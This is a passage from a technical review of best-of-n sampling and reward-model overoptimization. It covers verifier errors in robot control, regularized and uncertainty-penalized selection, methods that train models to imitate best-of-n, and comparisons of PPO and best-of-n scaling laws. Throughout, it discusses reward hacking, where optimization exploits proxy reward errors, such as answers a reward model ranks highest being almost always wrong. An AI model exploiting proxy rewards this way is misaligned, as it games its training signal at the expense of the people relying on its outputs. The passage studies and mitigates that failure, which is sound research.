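Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested soft selection in robot control in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*. Their system samples N short action sequences from π₀.₅, a vision-language-action model that produces robot movements from camera images and a written instruction. A verifier simulates each sequence and scores it, weighting safety and task progress equally. The robot executes the best sequence for five control steps, then the process repeats.

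The verifier is a physics simulator, so the team could choose its errors. They added random errors of about 10 cm to predicted object positions, or made the simulated arm respond too weakly or too strongly to commands. They ran 60 cases from the LIBERO-Safety benchmark ten times each, with N from 1 to 75. A safe completion means the robot finished the task without breaking a safety constraint.

| Selection | Safe completion | Episodes with a violation |
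|---|---|---|
| N = 1 | 43.8% | 10.3% |
| Best-of-75, perfect verifier | 49.8% | 4.5% |
| Best-of-75, average over the three errors | 47.0% | 9.1% |

Over all 60 cases, best-of-75 with a flawed verifier was somewhat better than no selection. Performance clearly declined in particular groups of tasks. When the simulated arm was too responsive, safe completion on the hardest human-safety tasks fell from 82% at N = 30 to 70% at N = 75. The researchers chose these groups after seeing the results, but the drop remained, from 77% to 64%, when they repeated the comparison with 18 runs per case.

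They then fixed N at 75 and tried soft selection at temperatures of 2, 0.5, 0.125 and 0.0625, measured in units of the typical spread of scores among candidates for the same decision.

| Verifier error | Best-of-75: safe completion / violations | Soft selection: safe completion / violations | Temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm too weak | 48.7% / 7.8% | 53.0% / 5.2% | 0.0625 |
| Arm too strong | 47.8% / 9.5% | 52.2% / 7.2% | 0.125 |
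| Noisy object positions | 44.5% / 9.8% | 45.8% / 8.2% | 0.5 |

Safe completion improved by at most about four percentage points, and those gains come from the temperatures that did well among the four tested. With 600 episodes per setting, a four-point gap is about 1.5 standard errors if the episodes are independent. No temperature was best on both measures for every type of error, and Khattar and colleagues call the benefit modest.

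The verifier's errors may not explain all of soft selection's gain. For both arm errors, soft selection with the flawed verifier safely completed more tasks than best-of-75 with the perfect one, which safely completed 49.8%. Even the perfect verifier looks only five steps ahead, so always picking the option it scores highest may itself be a mistake. The team didn't report results for soft selection with the perfect verifier, which would have tested this.

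They also refit the weights on safety and task progress to match the accurate simulator's scores. Across the cases they evaluated, at a softmax factor of 16, safe completion rose from 52.3% to 53.9% when the arm was too strong, but fell from 54.2% to 48.8% when the arm was too weak. For noisy positions, the fitted safety weight was zero, and both completions and violations rose.

In another analysis, with noisy object positions, the researchers kept only the actions that the verifier predicted to be safe and then chose the one with the most task progress. On the same saved decisions, the number of unsafe actions selected rose from 95 with 5 candidates to 161 with 75. The verifier had wrongly predicted that these actions were safe, so any rule that avoids them must use information beyond the verifier's own predictions.

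### Preferring responses that resemble the others

For text, the other sampled responses are one source of such information. Jinnai, Morimura and colleagues (2024), in *Regularized Best-of-N Sampling with Minimum Bayes Risk Objective for Language Model Alignment*, return the response that maximizes

$$r_{\text{proxy}}(x,y) + \beta\,\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n U(y,y_i),$$

where U measures how similar two responses are in meaning, by comparing numerical representations from a text-embedding model. At β = 0 this is best-of-n. With a very large β, it ignores the reward model and returns the response closest to all the others, a method called minimum Bayes risk decoding.

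In the first section's made-up example, the fourth summary beats the second by 0.3 points because of a tacked-on question. If the average similarity is 0.75 for the second summary and 0.60 for the fourth, the system switches to the second once β exceeds 2. The method assumes that reward models make more mistakes on unusual responses, so it requires a higher score to select one.

Jinnai and colleagues first tried a penalty based on KL divergence, as in reinforcement learning, but in most cases it did no better than best-of-n. The penalty relies on probabilities, which are a poor guide to how unusual a text's meaning is. "Yes I will do it" and "Yes I'll do it" count as entirely different responses, though they mean the same thing. The probability-based figures also varied widely, from 627 to 5,870 across 128 sampled responses to one prompt.

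The researchers tested the method on prompts from two public preference datasets, drawing up to 128 responses from each of two language models. They used three reward models as proxies and a more accurate one, Eurus, for gold rewards. The proxies' rank correlations with Eurus were only 0.32 to 0.40. The researchers report that the regularized rule beat both best-of-n and minimum Bayes risk decoding in a wide range of settings. They also found that best-of-n got worse beyond 32 draws when the proxy had little training data, so there was some overoptimization to prevent. The rule is weak on hard problems when most sampled responses share the same mistake, because the similarity term then favors that mistake.

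### Caution about unfamiliar responses

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, estimate how unfamiliar each response is to the reward model itself. (An ensemble of reward models can serve a similar purpose, by lowering the score when its members disagree.) They train a small network P to predict the reward model's internal activations T, taken from one of its layers, on ordinary responses from the language model. The system then returns the response that maximizes

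$$r_{\text{proxy}}(x,y) - \kappa\,\lVert P(x,y)-T(x,y)\rVert^2,$$

where κ sets the strength of the penalty. The small network should predict activations well for the kind of response it trained on and badly for unusual ones. Reinforcement learning researchers use the same kind of prediction error in reverse, as a bonus for exploring unfamiliar situations, which they call curiosity. Training the small network takes prompts but no human labels, and the penalty costs about as much to compute as the reward model's score.

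According to Yu and colleagues, the χ² method is too conservative because it penalizes all unlikely responses, including good ones. Their penalty instead depends on whether the response is unfamiliar to the reward model being used. They also prove that, in a simplified setting with linear rewards, the advantage of cautious selection over best-of-n grows at least as fast as √(log n).

Llama 3.2 3B generated up to 512 answers per problem, and OASST, an open reward model, scored them. An answer counted as correct only if it matched the known solution. "Penalty only" means choosing the most familiar response and ignoring the reward model's score.

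| Selection | GSM8K: peak → n = 512 | MATH-500: peak → n = 512 | BIG-Bench Hard: peak → n = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model only | 79.3% → 71.5% | 11.5% → 8.5% | 17.3% → 1.7% |
| Penalty only | 81.3% → 80.3% | 13.6% → 11.9% | 22.9% → 22.1% |
| Reward model and penalty | 82.6% → 81.1% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 18.5% → 11.0% |

On GSM8K, best-of-n loses about eight points between its peak and n = 512, while the combined rule loses only 1.5. The combined rule leads by 9.6 points at n = 512, but by only 3.3 when both methods are compared at their peaks. On each of the other two datasets, its lead at the peak is about one point. So the main benefit of caution is that a badly chosen n does much less harm.

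On two of the three datasets, the penalty alone did better than the penalty combined with the reward model's score. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of varied reasoning tasks, adding the score cut accuracy at n = 512 from 22.1% to 11.0%. The answers OASST ranked highest there were almost always wrong, much as in the phase that Yano and colleagues call reward hacking. The penalty can reduce the influence of such a reward model, but replacing the model would be better.

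The small network trained only on GSM8K problems, so the other two datasets also test whether the method transfers. Its advantage on them is less surprising because selection compares responses to the same prompt. If a new type of problem raises the prediction error equally for all the responses, their ranking doesn't change.

In another experiment on GSM8K, the researchers put the reward and the penalty on the same scale and varied the penalty's share of the total weight. Accuracy at n = 512 rose from 71.2% with no penalty to 76.0% with 40% of the weight on it and 81.0% with 80%, then fell to 79.8% with the penalty alone. They also tried the original curiosity method, which predicts the outputs of a random network instead of the reward model's activations. Its final accuracy never exceeded 74.9%, and its peak accuracy was always below the 78.9% that the reward model reached alone.

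## Training a model to imitate best-of-n

A system that uses best-of-64 generates 64 responses for every one it returns. To avoid this, several teams have fine-tuned language models to produce in a single draw what best-of-n would have selected. The extra computation then happens once, during training, and n changes from the number of draws to a setting in the training loss that determines how far the model should move from the reference policy.

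### From a number of draws to a penalty coefficient

Let π be the model in training, and let u be a response's rank among the reference policy's responses. When each response is unlikely, the best-of-n policy is nuⁿ⁻¹ times the reference policy, so the model's KL divergence from its target is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^{(n)}) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) - (n-1)\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[\log u] - \log n.$$

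Minimizing this is the same as maximizing

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[\log u] - \frac{1}{n-1}\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

This is reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, where the reward is log u and the penalty coefficient β is 1/(n−1). For example, β is 1/3 for best-of-4 and 1/63 for best-of-64. Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2025) derive this connection in *BOND*, as do Amini, Vieira and colleagues (2024) in *Variational Best-of-N Alignment*.

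Because n is only a coefficient here, it doesn't have to be a whole number. A developer who wants a KL divergence of 0.07 nats can train with n = 1.5, which means β = 2.

Sessa and colleagues conjecture that log u is harder to exploit than a raw score because it ignores the scale of the scores and rewards avoiding bad responses much more than finding excellent ones. Moving from rank 0.01 to 0.1 raises log u by 2.3, while moving from 0.9 to 0.99 raises it by only 0.1. But the target is still best-of-n, and they acknowledge that too large an n will eventually cause overoptimization.

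### Repeated rounds multiply n

Suppose a model imitates best-of-n perfectly, and a developer then applies best-of-m to that model with the same reward model. One draw from the trained model has a rank below t with probability tⁿ. All m draws do with probability

$$(t^n)^m = t^{mn},$$

which is the distribution of the highest of mn ranks. So best-of-m applied to a best-of-n policy is best-of-mn. Put another way, the best of m batch winners is the best of all mn responses. The proof requires both rounds to rank responses in the same order, so the rule fails if the developer retrains the reward model in between.

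Each round of best-of-m therefore multiplies n by m and adds log m to log n. The table shows repeated rounds of best-of-2, with KL divergences calculated with the standard formula.

| Rounds of best-of-2 | Equivalent n | KL from the previous round's policy (nats) | KL from the reference policy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.19 | 0.64 |
| 5 | 32 | 0.19 | 2.50 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.19 | 5.93 |

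Ten steps of 0.19 nats add up to only 1.93, but the final policy is 5.93 nats from the reference policy. A tight limit on each round therefore doesn't tightly limit the total, and the number of rounds sets the optimization budget.

### Estimating ranks during training

Computing the loss requires the rank of every response the model writes. The simplest way to estimate this rank is to draw M responses to the same prompt from the reference policy and count how many score lower. Amini and colleagues do this before training, so raising n later requires no new draws. On 5,000 prompts, a statistical test found no difference between the score distributions estimated from 250 and from 600 draws. At n = 10, even 32 draws per prompt gave competitive results.

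Errors in the rank u matter more at large n, because the loss multiplies log u by n − 1. For a response of rank 0.9, an estimate from 200 draws has a standard error of about 0.02. An error of that size shifts the target log probability by about 0.2 at n = 10 and 2.3 at n = 100.

A model can also learn to predict the rank. Sessa and colleagues tried this at n = 8 and came about as close to the best-of-8 policy as with counting. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, analyze a related case. They train a reward model on pairs in which the preferred response is a best-of-n winner and the rejected one is an independent draw from the reference policy. With unlimited data, its score is

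$$\log\frac{\pi^{(n)}(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)} + c(x),$$

where c depends only on the prompt. Reinforcement learning on this score with β = 1 would aim exactly at best-of-n. In practice, the rejected response usually comes from the same batch as the winner, and the result then holds only approximately, with the approximation improving as n grows.

### BoNBoN trains on the best and worst responses

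Gui and colleagues' BoNBoN method needs no reinforcement learning. For each prompt, the reference policy generates n responses, and the loss uses only the best and the worst.

The simplest part of the loss is ordinary fine-tuning on the winners. With enough data it leads to the best-of-n policy, but Gui and colleagues found only marginal improvement from it in practice. They add a term that compares the two responses. Best-of-n widens the gap in log probability between the best and worst by (n−1)(log u_best − log u_worst). The average log rank is −1/n for the best response and −(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n) for the worst, so the average widening is

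$$(n-1)\left(1+\frac12+\dots+\frac1{n-1}\right).$$

The log-probability gap between the best and worst responses should widen by 1 nat at n = 2 and by about 18 nats at n = 8. The second term of the loss penalizes the squared difference between this target and the model's actual widening. Training on this term alone can lower the probability of both responses, as long as the worst falls further, and in experiments the lost probability tended to go to very long responses. Fine-tuning on the best responses as well prevents this.

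The squared penalty sets the same target widening for every pair, but the correct widening depends on the two ranks. A short calculation shows that best-of-n doesn't exactly minimize this penalty, although Gui and colleagues describe it as the minimizer of both terms. Among best-of-m policies, with fractional m allowed, the penalty is smallest at m of about 6.7 for n = 8 and at m = 1.5 for n = 2.

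The BoNBoN paper tests its method on a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, using dialogue prompts and Reddit posts. At n = 8, the trained model's win rate on dialogue was around 85%, compared with the ideal 88.9%. DPO and IPO, baselines that train directly on preference pairs, nearly doubled the average response length at similar win rates. The same reward model ranked the training data and determined the win rates, so the experiment doesn't test for overoptimization.

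### Variational best-of-n

Amini and colleagues use reinforcement learning to train on the KL divergence above, with the exact best-of-n probabilities so that likely responses are handled correctly. They steered a small GPT-2 model toward positive movie reviews, using a sentiment classifier as the reward, and trained 32 or 33 models per method at different strengths. The table shows each trained method's share of the Pareto front, the models that no other model beat on both KL divergence and quality.

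| Method | Share of the front, win rate against KL | Share of the front, reward against KL |
|---|---|---|
| Variational best-of-n | 50% | 50% |
| DPO | 42% | 10% |
| Reinforcement learning on the raw score | 4% | 33% |
| BoNBoN | 4% | 7% |

Best-of-n itself did better than all of them. The result was similar on Reddit summaries, where a separate, larger reward model scored the outputs. Best-of-100 scored highest, and variational best-of-n came closest to it. Variational best-of-n clearly beat reinforcement learning on the raw score at sampling temperatures of 0.25 and 0.5, but the two were about equal at 0.75 and 1.

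### BOND and its moving target

BOND combines both directions of the KL divergence in a weighted sum called the Jeffreys divergence:

$$(1-w)\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^{(n)}\,\|\,\pi) + w\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^{(n)}).$$

The left term is the loss for ordinary fine-tuning on best-of-n winners. It penalizes the model for missing responses that best-of-n would return, and can leave its output too spread out. The right term is the reinforcement learning loss, which penalizes responses that best-of-n would rarely return and can make the output too narrow. Sessa and colleagues tested three weights on news summarization. With w = 0.5, the model's divergence from the target was small in both directions, while training on one direction alone left the divergence in the other larger.

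They then used the multiplication rule to avoid choosing n in advance. The model learns to imitate best-of-2 or best-of-4 of an anchor, which starts as the reference policy. Every 1,000 steps, the current model becomes the new anchor. Models trained toward a fixed n of 4, 8 or 16 stopped improving early, while the reward of the iterated models kept rising. At the same KL divergence, the fixed and iterated models had essentially the same reward.

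J-BOND, the practical version, needs only one response from the model and two from the anchor per prompt. Two anchor responses give little information about rank, so the reward is very crude. It is −log 16 if the model's response scores below both anchor responses, and 0 otherwise. A response of rank u gets −(1−u)² log 16 on average. This equals log u at the median, but at rank 0.9 it is −0.03 instead of −0.11, so J-BOND distinguishes less sharply between good responses than true best-of-2 does.

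The anchor's weights follow the model's as a moving average, which at the setting used is roughly equivalent to replacing the anchor every 50 steps. If the imitation were perfect, n would double about every 50 steps and the KL divergence would rise linearly. The KL divergence did rise linearly when J-BOND was used to train a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model, and J-BOND gained more reward per nat of KL than reinforcement learning on the raw score at four penalty strengths. J-BOND also scored higher on GSM8K (54.2% compared with 45.4%) and slightly higher on MATH (28% compared with 26.8%), though these figures come from each method's best checkpoint. A developer still has to decide when to stop training, because the reward that keeps improving is the proxy reward.

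Sessa and colleagues also found that J-BOND beat variational best-of-n. However, they replaced variational best-of-n's rank estimates with J-BOND's crude reward, because drawing hundreds of responses for each of millions of prompts was impractical. The result is therefore weak evidence against the original method.

### How closely the trained model matches its target

The standard formula gives the KL divergence of the best-of-n policy from the reference policy, but the divergence of a model trained to imitate it may be higher or lower. The three teams mostly use plots to show how closely their models match the best-of-n policy. BOND's plots show the distance to that policy falling during training, with ranks estimated from 32 draws per prompt. BoNBoN and variational best-of-n came closer to the best-of-n curve than most of the alternatives their developers tried, but didn't reach it. Amini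 and colleagues also found that plain fine-tuning on best-of-n winners moved the model too far from the reference policy, so a model trained to imitate a policy with a small KL divergence won't necessarily have a small one itself.

Another problem is that they report conflicting settings for their summarization experiment. They give n = 100, which means a target of 3.6 nats, but also β = 0.05, which by their own conversion means n = 21 and 2.1 nats.

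A model can have the same KL divergence from the reference policy as best-of-n without matching the best-of-n distribution. Suppose a model trained toward best-of-8 is 1.20 nats from the reference policy, as the formula requires, but its average log rank is −0.25 instead of −0.125. By the first equation in this section, it is still 0.875 nats from its target, because part of its divergence from the reference comes from changes that don't improve the rank. Measuring the average log rank as well as the KL divergence would reveal this, although both estimates carry sampling error.

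### Training for best-of-n at use

The multiplication rule also applies when a product uses best-of-m on a model already optimized against the same reward model. If the model imitates best-of-8, then best-of-32 on top of it amounts to best-of-256, or 4.55 nats. If gold reward peaks at n = 54, sampling from this model would reach the peak at only six or seven draws.

A model that will be used with best-of-m can also be trained for that use from the start. Suppose the goal is for the best of m responses from the trained model to beat the best of m from the reference policy. Starting from the reference policy, moving a little probability onto responses of rank v changes this win rate by an amount proportional to v^(2m−1), plus a constant. The exponent is 1 when m = 1 and 7 when m = 4. At m = 4, v⁷ is 0.48 for a response of rank 0.9 and 0.008 for a median one. Training should therefore put much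 more weight on top responses than it would for a model that answers once.

*InfAlign* (2024) transforms the reward before reinforcement learning, using an exponential function for best-of-n. In its experiments, the resulting model had higher best-of-32 win rates than models trained with other methods. On helpfulness dialogues and Reddit summaries, the gains were larger with 32 draws than with four. The paper also reports gains for worst-of-32, which returns the lowest-scoring of 32 responses.

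### Reinforcement learning can weaken best-of-n at large n

In *The Best of N Worlds*, Bagirov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) studied this problem for programming, where tests can be used to choose among many attempts. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen coding model with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares several responses to the same prompt. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts passes all the tests.

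| Model | CodeContests: pass@1 | CodeContests: pass@128 | LiveCodeBench: pass@1 | LiveCodeBench: pass@128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 21.1% | 54.1% | 21.1% | 51.0% |
| Reward: share of tests passed | 25.7% | 51.6% | 26.8% | 49.3% |
| Reward: all tests or nothing | 9.2% | 22.7% | 11.7% | 23.0% |

With the finer reward, the model's outputs became less varied, and it got better at single attempts but slightly worse at 128. This can happen if, for example, training raises the pass rate on one problem from 50% to 90% and lowers it on another from 2% to 0.1%. Average pass@1 then rises from 26% to 45%, but average pass@128 falls from 96% to 56%.

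With a correct checker, best-of-n raises the pass rate on every problem the model can sometimes solve, so a model that imitated it perfectly would have a higher pass@k for every k. The decline at k = 128 therefore suggests that reinforcement learning fell short of perfect imitation and suppressed rare correct solutions along with the wrong ones.

Bagirov and colleagues instead train on max@k, the average of the highest reward among k attempts. The model writes n attempts per problem, where n is at least k. Every group of k attempts earns its highest reward, and each member of the group gets credit for it. Sort the attempts from lowest to highest reward. The credit for attempt i is then

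$$\tilde r_i = \frac{1}{\binom nk}\left[\binom{i-1}{k-1}r_i + \sum_{j>i}\binom{j-2}{k-2}r_j\right],$$

where a binomial coefficient is zero if its top number is smaller than its bottom one. With four attempts that pass 0%, 20%, 50% and 100% of the tests, and k = 2, the credits are 0.28, 0.28, 0.33 and 0.50. The k lowest attempts always get equal credit, so training doesn't push the model to turn a very bad attempt into a merely bad one.

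Walder and Karkhanis had earlier derived this estimate for attempts sampled from the current model. GRPO also reuses attempts from slightly older versions of the model, and Bagirov and colleagues add an approximate correction for that. They report gains of up to 3.7 percentage points in max@k over other training methods, and improvements at small k too.

Max@k rewards a model for having a few very high scores among its attempts, which is useful when tests reliably identify correct programs. With a learned reward model, the same objective would favor responses whose scores vary widely. Yano and colleagues attribute the failure of best-of-n at large n to a wide spread of scores among incorrect answers.

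## Best-of-n and reinforcement learning at the same KL divergence

A model trained to imitate best-of-n has a target policy, and n determines how far that policy is from the reference policy. Ordinary reinforcement learning has no such target. It trains the model to increase the proxy reward, and the experimenter measures afterwards how far the model has moved. Gao and colleagues tested both methods using the same proxy and gold reward models, and found that reinforcement learning needed more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to raise the gold reward and to bring it down again.

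Gao and colleagues used proximal policy optimization (PPO), the standard algorithm for training language models on human feedback. In each round, the current model writes a batch of responses, the reward model scores them, and PPO raises the probability of those that scored higher than expected. A clipping rule removes the incentive to change a token's probability by more than about 20% in one round. In most runs, they added no penalty for moving away from the reference policy.

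### The reinforcement learning law

The gold reward followed the curve

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta\log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})}.$$

Its slope is α − β log d − β, which is zero at

$$d^* = \exp\!\left(\frac{\alpha}{\beta}-1\right), \qquad R(d^*) = \beta\,d^*.$$

The reinforcement learning gain falls to zero at d = exp(α/β), which is e times d*, the value of d at the peak. Since d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gain reaches zero at e², or about 7.4, times the KL divergence of the peak, compared with four times under the best-of-n law. With x = d/d*, the gain as a share of its maximum is x(1 − log x), which does not depend on α or β.

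| KL divergence relative to the method's own peak | Best-of-n: share of maximum gain | Reinforcement learning: share of maximum gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1/16 | 44% | 60% |
| 1/4 | 75% | 85% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 83% | 92% |
| 4 | 0% | 61% |
| 7.4 | −195% | 0% |

The reinforcement learning curve is flatter on both sides of its peak, although the first row probably overstates its reward. The law has an infinite slope at d = 0, which can't be right, and Gao and colleagues say it likely fails near the origin. They tried replacing log d with log(1 + d), which has a finite slope there, but that form extrapolated much worse. They also tried d(α − βd^γ), and the best fits had a small γ, which makes the curve nearly the same as the logarithmic one. The best-of-n law is this formula with γ = 1.

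The coefficients have different meanings in the reinforcement learning formula, where α is the gold reward at a KL divergence of one nat because log 1 is zero. Gao and colleagues found that they could use the same α for proxy reward models of every size and let only β shrink as the proxy grew. Taken literally, this means a small and a large reward model give the same gold reward at one nat, and the large one does better only beyond that.

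Under reinforcement learning, the location of the gold reward peak is very sensitive to β. If α/β is 3, the peak is at d = e², a KL divergence of about 55 nats. Cutting β by 10% moves the peak to 106 nats and raises the maximum gold reward by 26%. For best-of-n, the same cut raises the KL divergence at the peak by only 23% and the maximum gold reward by 11%. Small errors in a fitted β therefore matter much more when predicting where gold reward will start to fall in a training run than when predicting the same point for best-of-n.

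The evidence for the reinforcement learning law is somewhat weaker than for the best-of-n law. The team fitted the curve to the low-KL part of each run and checked it against the rest. They claim the best-of-n test, which went up to 60,000 draws, as an advance prediction, but they don't claim this for the reinforcement learning check.

Gao and colleagues used the law to estimate the benefit of collecting fresh human comparisons and retraining the reward model during training. Suppose k rounds each cover a distance d/k, every new reward model has the same α and β, and the distances add up. The total gold reward is then

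$$k\cdot\frac dk\left(\alpha-\beta\log\frac dk\right) = d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d+\beta\log k).$$

Retraining adds βd log k. It also multiplies both the height of the peak and the d at which it occurs by k. The peak can't keep growing this way for long, and the researchers expect the result to hold only up to some maximum k. It is reasonable to assume that distances add up if every round pushes the model in the same direction. For example, d adds if the scores are Gaussian and each round moves the mean by the same amount. If later reward models push in unrelated directions, the KL divergences add instead, and d grows only in proportion to √k.

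### Slower to improve and slower to decline

Gao and colleagues call reinforcement learning "far less KL-efficient" than best-of-n. They explain that best-of-n searches close to the reference policy, so its KL divergence grows like log n. Doubling the number of draws adds at most 0.69 nats. PPO changes the model a little at each step, building on the previous step, and without a KL penalty its KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps.

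Best-of-n and PPO give much more similar curves when gold reward is plotted against proxy reward instead of KL divergence. However, early in training, PPO had a larger gap between proxy and gold rewards, so it needed a larger increase in proxy reward to reach the same gold reward as best-of-n. Later, PPO peaked at a higher gold reward than best-of-n reached.

Best-of-n does overoptimize faster per nat of KL divergence, but this is misleading as advice on which method to use. A developer who stopped each method at its best point would have gotten better responses from PPO, at least according to the gold reward model's scores. The team mostly used default PPO settings and noted that other settings might give different trends.

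### A KL penalty worked like early stopping

Gao and colleagues also tested several strengths of KL penalty with a 1.2-billion-parameter policy and a proxy of the same size. With a stronger penalty, the policy settled at a smaller KL divergence, but the gold reward at any given KL divergence was the same as without a penalty. The penalty therefore had much the same effect on gold reward as stopping the unpenalized run early.

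With a penalty, the model reached a higher proxy reward at the same KL divergence, but its gold reward was no higher. The team therefore left the penalty out of their other runs, though they add that this result may be particularly sensitive to the training settings.

PPO also limits how far each update moves the policy from its recent version, which slows the growth of the KL divergence from the reference policy. Gao and colleagues report that this limit seems to cause less overoptimization than an explicit KL penalty, but they don't know why.

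### KL divergence that the proxy reward doesn't need

Some of a trained policy's KL divergence may have nothing to do with the reward. The earlier proof that the tilted policy is optimal also gives an exact way to measure this part. Take any policy π, and choose λ so that the tilted policy π_λ has the same average proxy reward. Writing the identity from that proof once for each policy and subtracting gives

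$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\lambda\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_\lambda).$$

The first term on the right is the smallest KL divergence that any policy with that average proxy reward can have. The second term is the KL divergence beyond that minimum.

Suppose the proxy scores are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1, and a trained policy has raised the average by 3.24, the same gain as best-of-1,000. This gain requires a KL divergence from the reference policy of at least 3.24²/2, or 5.25 nats. Best-of-1,000 has a KL divergence of 5.91 nats, which is 0.66 above the minimum. If the trained policy's KL divergence is 20 nats, it is 14.75 above the minimum.

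Harmless habits can produce a surplus. Suppose a model matches best-of-64 exactly, except that it has also learned to open every response with a phrase that the reference policy uses a tenth of the time. If the phrase has no effect on the score, the habit adds log 10, or 2.3 nats. The total is then 5.5 nats, which the standard formula would convert to an n of about 650, even though the reward model has no more influence than at n = 64. Real surplus changes may be less neutral, since they can make responses better or worse without affecting the score.

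The opposite case, a small but targeted change, is more worrying. In the earlier example, one response in a thousand is worthless but gets the top score. A trained policy that writes such a response 10% of the time, and is otherwise unchanged, is only 0.37 nats from the reference policy. Best-of-3 is farther away, at 0.43 nats, but returns a worthless response on only 0.3% of prompts.

### Uneven spending across prompts

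Best-of-n has nearly the same KL divergence on every prompt. Reinforcement learning can have different KL divergences on different prompts, and a penalty on the average encourages this. If the scores on a prompt are Gaussian with standard deviation s, the tilted policy at temperature λ has a KL divergence of s²/(2λ²) on that prompt and gains s²/λ in proxy reward, so it moves furthest on prompts where the scores are most spread out.

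This example has two prompts, one with s = 0.5 and one with s = 2, and an average budget of 3.17 nats, the figure for best-of-64. The table shows the largest possible proxy gains for each way of dividing the budget.

| Division of the budget | KL divergence, s = 0.5 | KL divergence, s = 2 | Average gain in proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 3.17 | 3.17 | 3.15 |
| Ideal for the proxy reward | 0.37 | 5.97 | 3.67 |

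Dividing the KL divergence unevenly across prompts raises the average proxy reward by 17%, but it optimizes the second prompt about as hard as best-of-1,000 would and the first less than best-of-3 would. As with the cost rule for choosing n, the most heavily optimized prompts may be those where the reward model makes its biggest errors, and the average KL divergence of 3.17 nats doesn't show this.

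This effect alone would give ideal reinforcement learning more proxy reward per nat of KL divergence than best-of-n, but Gao and colleagues observed the reverse. The surplus KL divergence in their PPO runs must have been large enough to outweigh this effect.

### Two ways of measuring the same quantity

Experimenters calculate the KL divergence of best-of-n with the standard formula and estimate a trained model's KL divergence from sampled responses. The formula overestimates the divergence of best-of-n, so correcting it would widen the gap between best-of-n and PPO, though only slightly for paragraph-length answers.

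Errors on the other side can be much larger. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, repeated the 2022 experiments with open models. A plain average of log ratios varies a lot between samples and can even come out negative, so for PPO they used

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi}\left[\tfrac12\left(\log\frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x)}\right)^2\right].$$

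Half the average squared log ratio is a good estimate of the KL divergence when the two policies are close, but a poor one when they are far apart. Their appendix doesn't specify whether x is a whole response or a single token. If x is a whole response, a reading of 150 nats, where they cut off their PPO plots, means that the average squared log ratio is 300. The true KL divergence is then at most √300, or 17.3 nats, because the square of an average can't exceed the average of the squares. If they applied the formula to each token and added the results, the reading would be much closer to the true KL divergence, provided that training changed each token's probability only slightly.

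The same estimator, half the average squared log ratio, would also distort the KL divergence of best-of-n. For a best-of-n winner of rank u, the log ratio is log n + (n−1) log u. Its mean is the standard KL formula, log n − (n−1)/n, and its standard deviation is (n−1)/n. For n = 12,500, the largest value that Coste and colleagues used, the formula gives 8.4 nats, but the estimator gives 36. They warn that the KL scales in their best-of-n and PPO plots differ, and lining up the two plots would mean comparing different quantities.

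Sampling settings are another source of mismatch. Coste and colleagues list a top-p of 0.9 for generating responses and 1.0 for PPO training. With a top-p of 0.9, the model samples each token from the smallest set of likely tokens that together hold at least 90% of the probability. This multiplies the probability of each token in the set by at most 1/0.9, which adds at most 0.105 nats of KL divergence per token. Over a 100-token answer, the restricted model could therefore diverge from the unrestricted model by as much as 10.5 nats before any selection. If the best-of-n samples came from the restricted model, the formula omits this divergence.

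### A trained policy is not the ideal policy

Papers on best-of-n often describe it as nearly equivalent to reinforcement learning. Aminian and colleagues, for example, cite Yang and colleagues for the claim that best-of-n is asymptotically equivalent to the KL-constrained reinforcement learning solution. That solution is the tilted policy, not a model that anyone has trained. Khalaf and colleagues likewise compare Best-of-Poisson with a tilted policy.

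PPO reaches the tilted policy only if it has a KL penalty, trains to convergence and uses a model flexible enough to represent that policy. Gao and colleagues' main runs had no explicit KL penalty, so the theoretical optimum was a policy that always returns the highest-scoring response. They measured KL divergence while the model was still training toward that optimum, and the equivalence theorems don't apply to those intermediate policies.

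Best-of-n can be almost indistinguishable from ideal reinforcement learning at a given KL divergence, while a real PPO run needs several times as many nats to reach the same proxy reward. These results are compatible because real PPO runs fall short of the ideal.

### Ensembles under both methods

Coste and colleagues tested whether an ensemble of reward models resists overoptimization better than a single one. Their policy was a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model, and a 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on human preferences supplied the gold rewards. They trained proxy reward models with 7 million, 44 million and 1.3 billion parameters on comparisons for 46,000 prompts. In some experiments, they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among people. Each ensemble had five proxies that differed only in the random seed for fine-tuning. They combined the proxies' scores by taking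 the mean, the lowest score, or the mean minus a multiple of the variance.

"Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization" ran best-of-n with up to 12,500 samples for each of 1,000 prompts, which took about 700 hours on A100 GPUs, and ran PPO for 3,000 steps. With the 44-million-parameter proxies, ensembles improved the final gold reward of best-of-n by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. Best-of-n did not overoptimize when it used the ensemble's lowest score or a variance penalty, but it did when it used the ensemble's mean score with noisy labels.

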